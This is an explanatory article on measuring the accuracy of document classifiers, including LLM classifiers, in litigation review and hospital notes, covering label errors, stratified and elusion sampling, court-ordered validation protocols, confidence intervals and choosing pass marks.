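Two labellers will agree on many documents by chance, especially when nearly all the documents are irrelevant. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this:

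κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each marked the same number of documents relevant but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people label 1,000 documents. Both mark 450 relevant, both reject another 450, and each marks 50 relevant that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the documents. Each marked half the documents relevant, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

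Kappa falls when relevant documents are rare, even if the labellers are just as accurate. In the next example, each labeller finds 90% of the relevant documents and wrongly marks 2% of the others as relevant, and their errors are independent.

| | Half the documents are relevant | 2% are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement (pₒ) | 89% | 96% |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 50% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.42 |
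| If one labeller marks a document relevant, how often the other does too | 88% | 44% |

This drop in kappa reflects a real problem, as the last row shows, although some people treat it as a flaw in the statistic. People's precision falls with prevalence, just as a classifier's does, and when only 2% of documents are relevant, more than half of each person's "relevant" marks are wrong. Comparing kappas from collections with different prevalence is therefore misleading, and a report should also give the underlying counts.

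Labels can also contain a systematic error despite a respectable kappa. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person and a language model agreed on 85% of 300 texts about diagnoses, for a kappa of 0.72. An annotator then checked 186 of the study's reference labels that were positive based on symptoms alone, and changed 118 to negative. Two people who misread a criterion in the same way can likewise reach a kappa of 1 with incorrect labels.

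### How label errors change the score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant. The expert finds 88 of them and wrongly marks 9 others, marking 97 in all. That is good work by human standards. Ahmadia and colleagues cite another 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack, in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

The classifier has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, so it correctly marks 95 of the 100 relevant documents and wrongly marks 18 of the other 900, for a total of 113. If its errors are independent of the expert's, it marks on average 95% of the 88 documents the expert marked correctly (83.6) and 2% of the 9 the expert marked wrongly (0.2). Both therefore mark about 83.8 of the same documents as relevant.

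| | True value | Measured against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95 / 100 = 95% | 83.8 / 97 = 86% |
| Precision | 95 / 113 = 84% | 83.8 / 113 = 74% |

The expert's mistakes alone cause both gaps. If the organisation had required 90% recall, it would have rejected a classifier that met the requirement. Even a perfect classifier would score only 91% recall and 88% precision against this expert. Cormack and Grossman (2017) note in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that the computer scientist Ellen Voorhees once put a similar ceiling, the "practical upper bound" for search systems, at 65% recall and 65% precision, because people agreed with one another only that well.

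The distortion grows when relevant documents are rarer. In a sample of 10,000 documents with 100 relevant, an expert with the same error rates finds 88 of them and wrongly marks 99 others as relevant. The classifier's true recall is still 95%, but its measured recall is about 46%. The remedy that takes the least work here is to have a second expert check all 187 documents that the first one marked relevant. This removes most of the false marks but doesn't recover the relevant documents the first expert missed.

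If the classifier and the expert make the same mistakes, the test overstates the classifier's accuracy instead. In the 1,000-document example, a classifier that copied every one of the expert's errors would score 100% on both recall and precision, although its true recall was 88% and its true precision 91%. The test would rank it above the classifier that found 95 of the 100 relevant documents. Shared mistakes are likely when the prompt and the labelling guide misread the category in the same way. They are also a risk when a second language model supplies the reference labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that such a judge may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades.

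### Label errors in medicine

Researchers have long had people copy facts from patients' charts into databases, a task called medical record abstraction. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found an average error rate of 6.57%. Results ranged from 0.7% to about 28%, partly because researchers count errors differently, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital's error rate. Error rates also differ from agreement rates. Two abstractors who each got 6.57% of yes-or-no entries wrong, independently of each other, would agree on about 88% of them.

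More recent studies still find errors of this size. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a manual review of radiation oncology records found that about 7.5% of the routine data used as reference answers did not match the reviewed values. Double labelling helps but does not remove all errors. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two independent reviewers and an expert adjudicator, yet roughly a third of the "data sharing" labels that the team audited needed correction, largely because people had understood the definition differently.

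An audit of MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which language models calculate medical scores from patient notes, found the largest effect of label errors on measured accuracy. The test's creators had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, extract the facts from each note and used scripts to compute the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers five times without seeing the originals. They kept the answers on which at least four runs agreed, plus some near-agreements, and concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, mostly without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new label in 74% of cases and with the original in 20%.

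Faulty labels can substantially change a model's measured accuracy. In the audit, leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels than against the corrected ones. That gap may be somewhat too large, because Gemini supplied most of the corrected labels and the models being graded may share some of its mistakes. The audit also does not measure human error, because GPT-4 helped produce the original labels.

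In 66 of the cases, the recomputed answer was that the note did not support the calculation, but the original test required a calculated result. Documents to be classified can also lack the information needed to choose a label, so the people labeling them need a "cannot tell" option. Without it they have to guess, and the test then scores the classifier against their guesses.

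## Drawing a representative sample

Even perfect labels give a misleading accuracy score if the labelled documents are unrepresentative. An organisation can usually afford to label at most a few thousand documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands or more, so it has to infer the classifier's accuracy on the rest. That inference is sound if the sample is representative, meaning that every document the classifier will handle had a known, non-zero chance of selection.

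Under this definition, whether a sample is representative depends on how it was drawn, so a representative sample may not look typical. A random sample will sometimes contain too many contracts or too few emails, but statisticians can calculate how much chance is likely to affect the result. They can't do this if someone picked the documents by eye or kept redrawing the sample until it looked right.

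Organisations often test on samples that don't meet this definition. A convenience sample is whatever is easiest to get, such as last week's notes or a folder a colleague has already labelled, and nobody knows what chance other documents had of being included. The buyer's own documents had no chance of selection for a vendor's benchmark, even if the vendor drew a careful random sample. The examples a lawyer used to write the prompt tend to be clear or instructive, so they are a poor guide to ordinary documents.

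### Keeping test documents away from the prompt

People improve a prompt by running it on some documents, reading the mistakes and rewording it. The prompt's score on those documents is then too high, because some of the rewording fixes mistakes on them without helping on other documents.

Choosing the prompt that scores best on a sample also inflates the reported score through luck, even if nobody reads the individual mistakes. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on a sample with 50 relevant documents, and every prompt has a true recall of 80%. Each should find about 40 of them, but if the prompts' errors are independent, the luckiest prompt will find about 45. The team will choose that prompt and report 90% recall. Real prompts tend to miss the same documents, so the effect is usually smaller.

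Ahmadia and colleagues recommend developing the prompt on a small, diverse set of documents, then measuring it on a random sample from the target collection before running it on the whole collection. If the result is too low, the team revises the prompt. By then the team has seen the score and probably the missed documents, so the next test needs a fresh sample. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the same practice for TAR 1, where teams label a new random sample if they have already used the control set to guide training. A team can prepare for this by drawing one large random sample at the start, shuffling it, and labelling one batch for each test.

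### Simple random and stratified samples

A simple random sample gives every document the same chance of selection. The team can compute recall directly from the sample, without any adjustment.

For a stratified sample, the team first divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata might be date ranges, document types or custodians (the employees whose files a firm has collected). This lets the team label extra documents from a small or important group. But documents in different strata then have different chances of selection, and the team has to correct for that. If a stratum holds N documents and the team labels n of them, each labelled document stands for N / n documents:

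estimated relevant documents = sum over all strata of N × (relevant documents in the sample / n)

The team estimates the number of relevant documents found in the same way. Recall is the second estimate divided by the first.

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 notes, 2,000 of them from a dialysis clinic, and labels 1,000.

| | Main wards | Dialysis clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
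| Notes labelled | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Notes that each labelled note stands for | 140 | 6.67 | |
| Relevant notes in the sample | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Of these, notes the classifier found | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Estimated relevant notes | 4,900 | 400 | 5,300 |
| Estimated relevant notes found | 4,200 | 160 | 4,360 |
| Recall | 86% | 40% | 82% |

Without the weights, recall would appear to be 54 / 95, or 57%, because the clinic supplies 30% of the labelled notes but only 2% of all notes. Leaving out the weights can also inflate a result, as it did for the dementia-screening workflow with a reported sensitivity of 96%.

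The overall figure of 82% does not show the classifier's failure at the clinic. A simple random sample of 1,000 notes would probably not have revealed the failure either, because only about 20 of the notes would have come from the clinic, and perhaps four of those would have been relevant.

### What skews a sample

Teams often set aside scans, images and foreign-language files before they draw the sample, because the classifier cannot read them or handles them badly. The sample then cannot include those files, and the test can overstate recall. If 200 of 2,000 relevant documents are unreadable scans and the classifier finds 80% of the other 1,800, the test will show 80% recall, but the classifier has found only 72% of all the relevant documents.

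The Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) settled disputes about document searches in lawsuits brought by Uber passengers over sexual assault. It requires the parties to review images, videos, and certain spreadsheets and foreign-language documents without first filtering them by text, if they reasonably believe the files are relevant. An organisation can reasonably exclude these files from its classifier if people review them instead. Its test report should then give the number of excluded files and state that the recall figure does not cover them.

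**Near-duplicates and email threads.** *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018), issued in an antitrust case against chicken producers, required the parties to remove exact copies before searching. It also allowed them to drop any email whose full text appears in a later message of the same thread. Removing exact copies leaves near-copies behind, such as newsletters with different footers or clinical notes that a doctor copied from the day before and extended by a line.

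Suppose 1,000 emails are relevant, and 600 of them are near-copies of one announcement, which the classifier finds every time. If it finds only half of the other 400, its recall is still 80%. Counting each group of near-copies once would give about 50%. A near-copy of a document that the team used for tuning can also end up in the test set, so a whole thread, or all of one patient's notes, should go on the same side of the split between tuning and test data.

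A hospital cannot sample next year's notes, so in its baseline test it has to assume that future notes will resemble past ones. This assumption is safer if the sample comes from recent weeks and from every clinic that will use the classifier, rather than from an archive that predates the current record system.

The same question came up in FTC v. Uber, over the sample of 300 rejected documents. eDiscovery Today reports that Uber wanted to draw the sample from the trained model's output. The judge preferred the first training documents, partly because Uber could supply them sooner. He also noted that the share of documents marked responsive had stayed near 10%, which suggested the reviewers had been consistent. That is reasonable but weak evidence, because reviewers can change which documents they mark responsive while the share stays the same.

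### Sampling only the discard set

Many litigation teams estimate recall by sampling only the documents that nobody has read. In a TAR 2 review, people have already read and approved every document that the software helped them find, so a second look at those can seem unnecessary. The calculation is:

estimated recall = documents marked relevant / (documents marked relevant + elusion rate × size of discard set)

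This elusion-only method assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes, and any mistakes they did make raise the estimate. The formula counts a document wrongly marked relevant as a success, and it leaves out a relevant document that was wrongly rejected, because that document is neither among those marked relevant nor in the unread pile.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by the e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest, uses a hypothetical collection of five million documents to illustrate the problem.

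| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers rejected | Nobody read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

A sample of the unread documents alone gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. (The article's own table misprints the total as 530,000, but its calculation uses 605,000.)

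Almost all of the difference comes from the documents that reviewers rejected. Correcting only for the wrong "relevant" marks would lower the estimate to 74%. The example supposes that reviewers rejected 57% of the relevant documents they read, which is a high rate, though some of the human assessors in Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study did worse. If reviewers were more careful, and 5% of the documents they rejected were relevant instead of 40%, recall would be 66%, still ten points below the elusion-only figure.

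Real reviews have shown gaps of this size. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to a review of 169,000 documents, taken from a collection of more than 300 million. ACEDS quotes five pairs of results:

| Recall from the discard sample alone | Recall from sampling all groups | Gap in percentage points |
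|---|---|---|
| 94% | 65% | 29 |
| 89% | 69% | 20 |
| 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 67% | 42% | 25 |
| 91% | 55% | 36 |

These are only some of the study's comparisons, so the typical gap may be smaller. The researchers call it "pure fiction" to assume that reviewers' "relevant" marks are all accurate. In the Redgrave test, the same two approaches estimated the recall of a TAR 2 review at 100% and 64%.

The formula is also wrong when an LLM makes the final decision, even though no reviewers have rejected anything. In the earlier 100,000-document example, the classifier marked 2,400 documents relevant and missed 400. Its recall was 80%, but the elusion-only formula gives 2,400 / 2,800, or 86%, because it counts false positives as relevant documents. More false positives would raise the figure further. If people check the LLM's marks before production, any relevant documents they wrongly reject add further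 error.

Ahmadia and colleagues describe a variant that combines the elusion rate with a separate estimate of prevalence. It works only if the discard sample covers everything the process rejected, including documents rejected by reviewers. In the five-million example, a perfect prevalence estimate combined with a sample of only the unread documents would give a recall of 1 − 80,000 / 605,000, or 87%, which is even further from the true recall than 76%. Including the documents that reviewers rejected in the discard sample would give 37%.

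### What courts have ordered

Maura Grossman designed the three-group sample in the ACEDS example for the chicken case, in which the court had appointed her special master to handle disputes of this kind. Under Gilbert's order, a party that uses TAR must sample 500 documents that its process identified as relevant, 500 that reviewers rejected and 2,000 that nobody read. It must mix them and have a lawyer who knows the case label them without seeing the earlier decisions. The other side then receives a table showing each document's group and new label, and copies of any non-privileged relevant documents that the review missed. A party that uses only human reviewers must also sample 3,000 documents, including 2,500 that its reviewers rejected.

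The order defines the collection as whatever remains after the parties have applied the search terms, and it assumes that this collection is complete without testing the terms. In an example from ACEDS, search terms keep half of the relevant documents and TAR finds 70% of those, so the whole process has a recall of 35%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that recall should always describe the overall effort, and accuses vendors and commentators of exempting keyword searches and human review from testing.

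In the Uber passenger cases, the Northern District of California ordered the parties to agree on sampling that would measure "end-to-end recall", the share of relevant documents in the original collection that remain after the search terms, the software and the human review. The court also allowed the plaintiffs' reviewers to label the non-privileged documents in the validation sample without knowing how Uber had labelled them.

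ACEDS says the court rejected a proposal by Uber to rely on an elusion sample alone, but the order does not support this. Uber had already promised in its draft to report how many sampled documents were relevant among those its reviewers had accepted, those they had rejected and those nobody had read. ACEDS also says the final protocol, which followed in May 2024, adopted the sample sizes from the chicken case.

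A New Jersey court did reject a discard-only approach in the Insulin Pricing litigation. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), Express Scripts, a defendant, planned to exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its elusion sample. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh feared that this would make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable", and ordered the company to draw its sample from all the documents subject to TAR, as in the chicken case.

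Singh was reluctant to impose the other side's method and relied on the limited evidence that Express Scripts had offered, so her ruling is not a general ban on elusion-only tests. She also declined, for now, to make the company disclose which group each sampled document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs cannot tell whether the software or the reviewers missed a document.

### When one random sample is enough

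An organisation that rejects the elusion-only method can use a simple random sample instead of three strata. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling the whole reviewed collection this way in most cases, even when people, TAR and an LLM have each handled part of it. Such a sample includes documents that reviewers wrongly accepted or rejected, needs no weights, and is easy to explain to a judge. In their example, a team samples 1,600 of a million documents and finds 400 relevant ones. The combined process had identified 350 of these, so recall is 87.5%. If the result had been poor, the team could have investigated each method separately.

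People on both sides of this debate have interests in it. Relativity employs most of the authors who recommend the single sample. O'Halloran and colleagues criticised an unnamed company's elusion-only method, and ACEDS identifies that company as Relativity. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in the Uber and insulin cases, and plaintiffs benefit from tests that expose gaps in a production. Grossman designed the three-group sample and co-wrote the 2024 comparison, but in the dispute over Uber's protocol she was Uber's expert and Forrest was the plaintiffs'.

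The two sides agree more on the main point than their interests suggest. A simple random sample of the five million documents would also have shown a recall of about 37%. They differ more over TAR 2. Ahmadia and colleagues still list elusion testing as an acceptable approach for it and treat the unread documents as the main concern. The evidence from O'Halloran and colleagues counts against this view, because human errors caused much of the problem.

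The single sample may contain few relevant documents. At 2% prevalence, 1,600 documents would include only about 32. Stratifying can also give a more precise estimate for the same amount of labelling. In the five-million example, 3,000 documents split as in the chicken case would measure recall to within about 2.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about 5 points for a simple random sample of the same size.

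In routine cases where relevant documents are reasonably common, a simple random sample is better because there is less to get wrong. Stratified sampling is worth the extra work when relevant documents are rare, or when an organisation needs a separate estimate for one custodian or clinic.

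## How many documents to check, and what counts as a pass

A random sample gives an estimate of recall, but a second sample from the same collection would give a slightly different one. Before testing a classifier, an organisation has to decide how much of this variation it can tolerate, because that determines how many documents people must label. It also has to decide what result is good enough.

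### Confidence intervals

Suppose a sample contains 100 relevant documents and the classifier finds 85, for an estimated recall of 85%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate. If the team drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true recall. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for wrong reference labels or files the team excluded from sampling.

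Textbooks usually give this formula:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of documents it is calculated from, which for recall is the number of relevant documents in the sample. The formula works badly when p is close to 0 or 1, as elusion rates and good recall figures usually are. If a classifier finds all 12 relevant documents in a sample, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true value. When the true rate is 0.5%, the "95%" interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79% with a sample of 592.

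For small samples they recommend an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, or a very similar Bayesian one. Wilson's formula is:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z√n / (n + z²)) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

Here x is the number of successes, p is x / n, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 85 successes out of 100, the interval runs from 76.7% to 90.7%. It extends further below 85% than above it because recall has more room to be lower than higher.

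Research on testing AI systems gives the same advice. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, with 100 test questions, textbook intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results.

Small samples give wide confidence intervals. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in clinical notes written by AI scribes, programs that draft notes from consultations. When clinicians checked samples of the reported errors, they confirmed 20 out of 21 in one sample (interval 77.3% to 99.2%) and 12 out of 12 in another (75.8% to 100%). Even the perfect score is compatible with nearly a quarter of the reported errors being false alarms.

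Wilson's interval is an approximation, and a 95% interval sometimes contains the true value slightly less than 95% of the time. The "exact" interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, always contains it at least 95% of the time. For 85 out of 100, the exact interval runs from 76.5% to 91.4%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is required, as it might be under a contract or court order. An exact limit is also safer when only one end of the range matters and errors are rare. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) cites research showing that the one-sided version of Wilson's interval is systematically biased. If a sample of 300 documents contains no errors, the one-sided Wilson limit on the error rate is 0.89%, and the exact limit is 0.99%.

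### Why 385 documents are rarely enough

To find a sample size, the team can turn the textbook formula around:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

With a margin of error of five percentage points and p at 50%, the worst case, the required sample size, n, is 385. The size of the collection hardly matters. Even for 8,482 documents, n falls only to 368.

A sample of 385 documents is enough to estimate prevalence to within five percentage points. Recall, however, is a share of the relevant documents, so estimating it that closely takes 385 relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues say that people in litigation commonly confuse these two requirements. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* says that people who promise a "margin of error of ±5%" often mean only that they will sample 385 documents at random.

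| Prevalence | Documents to label to get 385 relevant ones | Relevant documents in a sample of 385 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | about 193 |
| 10% | 3,850 | about 39 |
| 2% | 19,250 | about 8 |
| 0.5% | 77,000 | about 2 |

In *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), researchers used an LLM to screen 8,482 sources for a literature review and checked a sample of 368, enough for a five-point margin of error. The LLM had marked only 11 of these "yes". The paper reports 96% agreement between the LLM and the researchers. If that figure covers the whole sample, there were about 15 disagreements, more than the number of "yes" votes, so the figure is weak evidence about recall.

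The requirement of 385 relevant documents is for the worst case. If recall is near 80%, a five-point margin requires 246 relevant documents, which means labeling a total of 12,300 documents at 2% prevalence. That is still more than most teams can label. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest samples of 1,000 to 3,000 "or more" when prevalence is below 10%. At 2%, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 relevant documents and give a margin of about ten points, so a team that wants a five-point margin needs a sample well above 3,000.

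A team that doesn't know the prevalence can shuffle the collection and label documents in order until it has found a fixed number of relevant ones, say 100. This doesn't bias the recall estimate as long as the decision to stop depends only on the human labels, not on whether the classifier agreed.

### Ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500

When relevant documents are rare, a large sample can still leave recall very uncertain. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents. An initial sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are relevant. The review marks 8,500 documents relevant and discards the other 491,500. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones.

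| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 0.67% | 0.35% to 1.2% |
| Relevant documents missed | 3,290 | 1,720 to 5,900 |
| Recall | 67% | 41% to 83% |

After reading 1,500 documents, the lawyers still can't tell whether the review found most of the relevant documents or fewer than half.

The uncertainty is even greater, because this calculation treats the 10,000 as known although it was estimated from a sample. If that sample also had 1,500 documents, 30 of them relevant, the true number of relevant documents could be between about 7,000 and 14,200. Allowing for both sources of error widens the interval for recall to roughly 33% to 84%.

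The lawyers can narrow the range for recall by also sampling the 8,500 documents that the review marked relevant. The example implies that about 79% of them, or 6,700, really are relevant, and a sample of 400 would measure that share to within about four points. Recall is then 6,700 divided by 6,700 plus the number missed, which gives a range of roughly 53% to 80%, about half as wide as before.

A team that samples the two groups at different rates cannot put the result directly into Wilson's formula. Webber tested nine kinds of interval on simulated legal searches. Treating recall as a simple proportion gave "95%" intervals that contained the true recall only 70% of the time. The method he recommends repeatedly draws plausible numbers of relevant documents for each group, based on the samples, and calculates recall each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. He also found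 that putting about 80% of the labels into the discard set kept the interval close to its narrowest, though it makes the precision estimate less certain.

Small discard samples can also make the recall estimate too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it discards. Its recall is 25%, but with 100 documents sampled from each group, the average estimate is 31%. About one time in 20, the discard sample contains no relevant documents and the estimate is 100%.

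### When the sample contains no misses

If a sample of n discarded documents contains no relevant ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true elusion rate is at most about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is r, the chance of drawing n documents with no relevant ones is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. For example, if a sample of 300 discarded documents contains no relevant ones, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the discard set is relevant.

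One percent of a large discard set can be a lot of documents. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) describes a search for papers about LLM benchmarks that kept 14,767 records and discarded 980,323 at one stage. The author checked 200 of the discarded records at random and found none that belonged in the collection. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the discarded records could belong, or about 14,700 papers. That is about as many as the search kept, so the sample cannot rule out a recall of 50%. To show that this stage lost no more than a tenth of the eligible papers, the author would have had to check about 1,800 discarded records and find none that belonged.

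### Using the classifier's scores to save labels

When a classifier scores each document, the relevant documents it misses tend to score just below the threshold. A team can divide the discard set into strata by score, label a larger share of the borderline documents, and weight the results as in any stratified sample.

The classifier in the earlier example discards 97,600 documents, 400 of them relevant, so a simple random sample of 1,500 discarded documents would contain about six relevant ones. But if 300 of the 400 are among 7,600 borderline documents and the other 100 are among 90,000 with low scores, the team can expect to find about 21 by sampling about 500 from the borderline group and 1,000 from the rest. Its estimate of the number missed would then be as precise as one from a simple random sample nearly twice as large.

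Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, found a similar saving in a simulation with 1.7 million online comments. They built a keyword filter that caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although its overall accuracy was nearly 95%. A language model then scored the comments the filter had left up. The best way of stratifying the sample by these scores saved up to half the labels that a simple random sample needed, while the worst ways saved none. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which documents are relevant.

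Savings can be smaller. In a design that already combined an LLM's ratings with human ones, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that varying the sampling rate between two strata cut the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%. The most efficient split between strata depends on error rates the team doesn't yet know. Wei and colleagues estimate them from a small pilot sample, but *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) warns that pooling the pilot labels with the later ones can introduce bias. A team can avoid this bias by fixing the split in advance.

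Strata with few labels can also make the estimate unstable. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a classifier to find pregnant crash victims in police reports, and checked reports scored between 0.30 and 0.95 most heavily. Only 25 labels went to the 1,467 lowest-scoring reports, so each label represented about 59 reports, and one unexpected label would shift the estimate by about 59.

### Choosing the pass mark

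A pass mark is the lowest result at which the organisation will rely on the classifier. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the recall target should be proportional to the case, so a major patent lawsuit may need a higher target than a routine employment dispute. They reject the common belief that a review is complete once recall reaches a standard figure such as 75% or 80%.

The balance between recall and precision depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing one relevant note does as much harm as 20 needless checks, a hospital should keep lowering its threshold as long as each additional relevant note it finds comes with fewer than 20 additional false positives. A law firm that produces documents without reading them needs a higher minimum for precision, because a false positive may be a confidential document the opponent has no right to see.

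The performance of the people or software being replaced is another guide to setting the pass mark, but the organisation has to measure it. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 study in which lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. *Annex 22*, draft guidance for medicine manufacturers by PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, would require an AI model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, and notes that this requires knowing how well that process performs. The guidance is only an analogy for document classifiers, because it excludes LLMs from critical manufacturing uses. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that it was still a draft in August 2026.

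The draft also allows different pass marks for different subgroups, and asks for enough test data in each. In the earlier hospital example, overall recall was 82%, but the classifier found only 24 of the 60 relevant notes sampled from the dialysis clinic. The interval for the clinic's recall is 29% to 53%, so a minimum of 70% for every clinic would have exposed the problem. But each added minimum makes a good classifier more likely to fail by chance. A classifier with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent subgroup tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all. An organisation should set minimums only for the groups where a failure would matter most.

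### Why an elusion cap is a weak pass mark

Some parties set a maximum elusion rate instead of a minimum recall. The Cerebras order, for example, has a 3% limit. Suppose a classifier correctly marks 5,000 documents relevant and discards 95,000, of which 3% are relevant. It meets the limit but has missed 2,850 relevant documents, so its recall is 5,000 / 7,850, or 64%.

The recall that a 3% cap allows depends on prevalence. The figures below assume that the classifier makes no false positives.

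| Prevalence | Lowest recall that meets a 3% elusion cap |
|---|---|
| 30% | 93% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 3% or less | 0% |

When 3% or fewer of the documents are relevant, a classifier that marks none as relevant still passes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the same relation for errors in unreviewed LLM answers, and concludes that remaining error rates can be compared fairly only within the same set of answers. For the same reason, a cap that a firm used in its last case may be far too loose for its next one.

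A team that prefers to test elusion can calculate the maximum elusion rate from its recall target. With 5,000 relevant documents found, 80% recall allows 1,250 misses, so the maximum elusion rate for a discard set of 95,000 documents should be 1.3%.

### The estimate or the lower limit?

A pass mark of 80% recall can mean that the estimate must reach 80%, or that the lower end of the confidence interval must. A classifier that finds 85 out of 100 relevant documents passes under the first rule but fails under the second, because its interval starts at about 77%. It would have to find 88 of the 100 to pass under the second rule.

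The next table shows how often a classifier would pass under each rule with a sample of that size.

| True recall | Passes if the estimate must reach 80% | Passes if the lower limit must reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | under 1% |
| 80% | 56% | 3% |
| 85% | 93% | 25% |
| 90% | over 99% | 80% |

The first rule accepts a classifier that falls five points short about one time in seven. The second rule almost never does, but it rejects a classifier with 85% recall three times out of four. If the sample had 400 relevant documents, that classifier would pass the second rule about 74% of the time.

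The stricter rule suits uses where relying on a bad classifier would do serious harm and the organisation can label enough documents. A compromise is to require, for example, an estimate of at least 85% and an interval whose lower end is at least 75%. A classifier that finds 85 out of 100 relevant documents would just meet both requirements. Whichever rule an organisation chooses, it should report the interval, because "80% recall" from 20 relevant documents is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 400.

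### Showing that the classifier is no worse than people

An organisation that wants to replace human reviewers may care less about a fixed recall figure than about whether the classifier does as well as they do. It can use a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials, to check whether the classifier could be worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will seldom find one even when the classifier is much worse.

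Suppose an expert identifies 200 relevant documents in a random sample that the classifier and the usual reviewers have both labelled.

| | Reviewers found it | Reviewers missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier found it | 124 | 30 | 154 |
| Classifier missed it | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The classifier's recall is 77%, two points higher than the reviewers' 75%. Because both labelled the same documents, the uncertainty in this difference comes almost entirely from the 56 documents that only one of them found. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5.3 to +9.3 points, so the classifier passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of ten points but narrowly fails one with a margin of five.

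The margin should reflect how many additional misses the organisation can accept. In a collection with 10,000 relevant documents, a margin of five percentage points allows up to 500 more misses. A margin of zero is impractical, because a classifier exactly as good as the reviewers would fail the test about 97% of the time. An organisation that takes the draft *Annex 22* rule of "at least as high" literally would therefore find it hard to prove that its classifier complies.

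The expert whose labels serve as the reference must not be one of the reviewers in the comparison, since that reviewer would score 100%. A non-inferior classifier can still be unacceptable if the reviewers themselves find only half of the relevant documents, so the organisation also needs a minimum recall.

### Setting the pass mark before the test

If people choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that the classifier meets. They can lower the target, switch from recall to elusion, or exclude a subgroup on which the classifier did badly. Repeating the test has a similar effect. A classifier with 75% recall has a 15% chance of passing the 80% rule on one sample, but a 55% chance of passing at least once in five fresh samples. Regular checks after deployment raise the same problem over a longer period.

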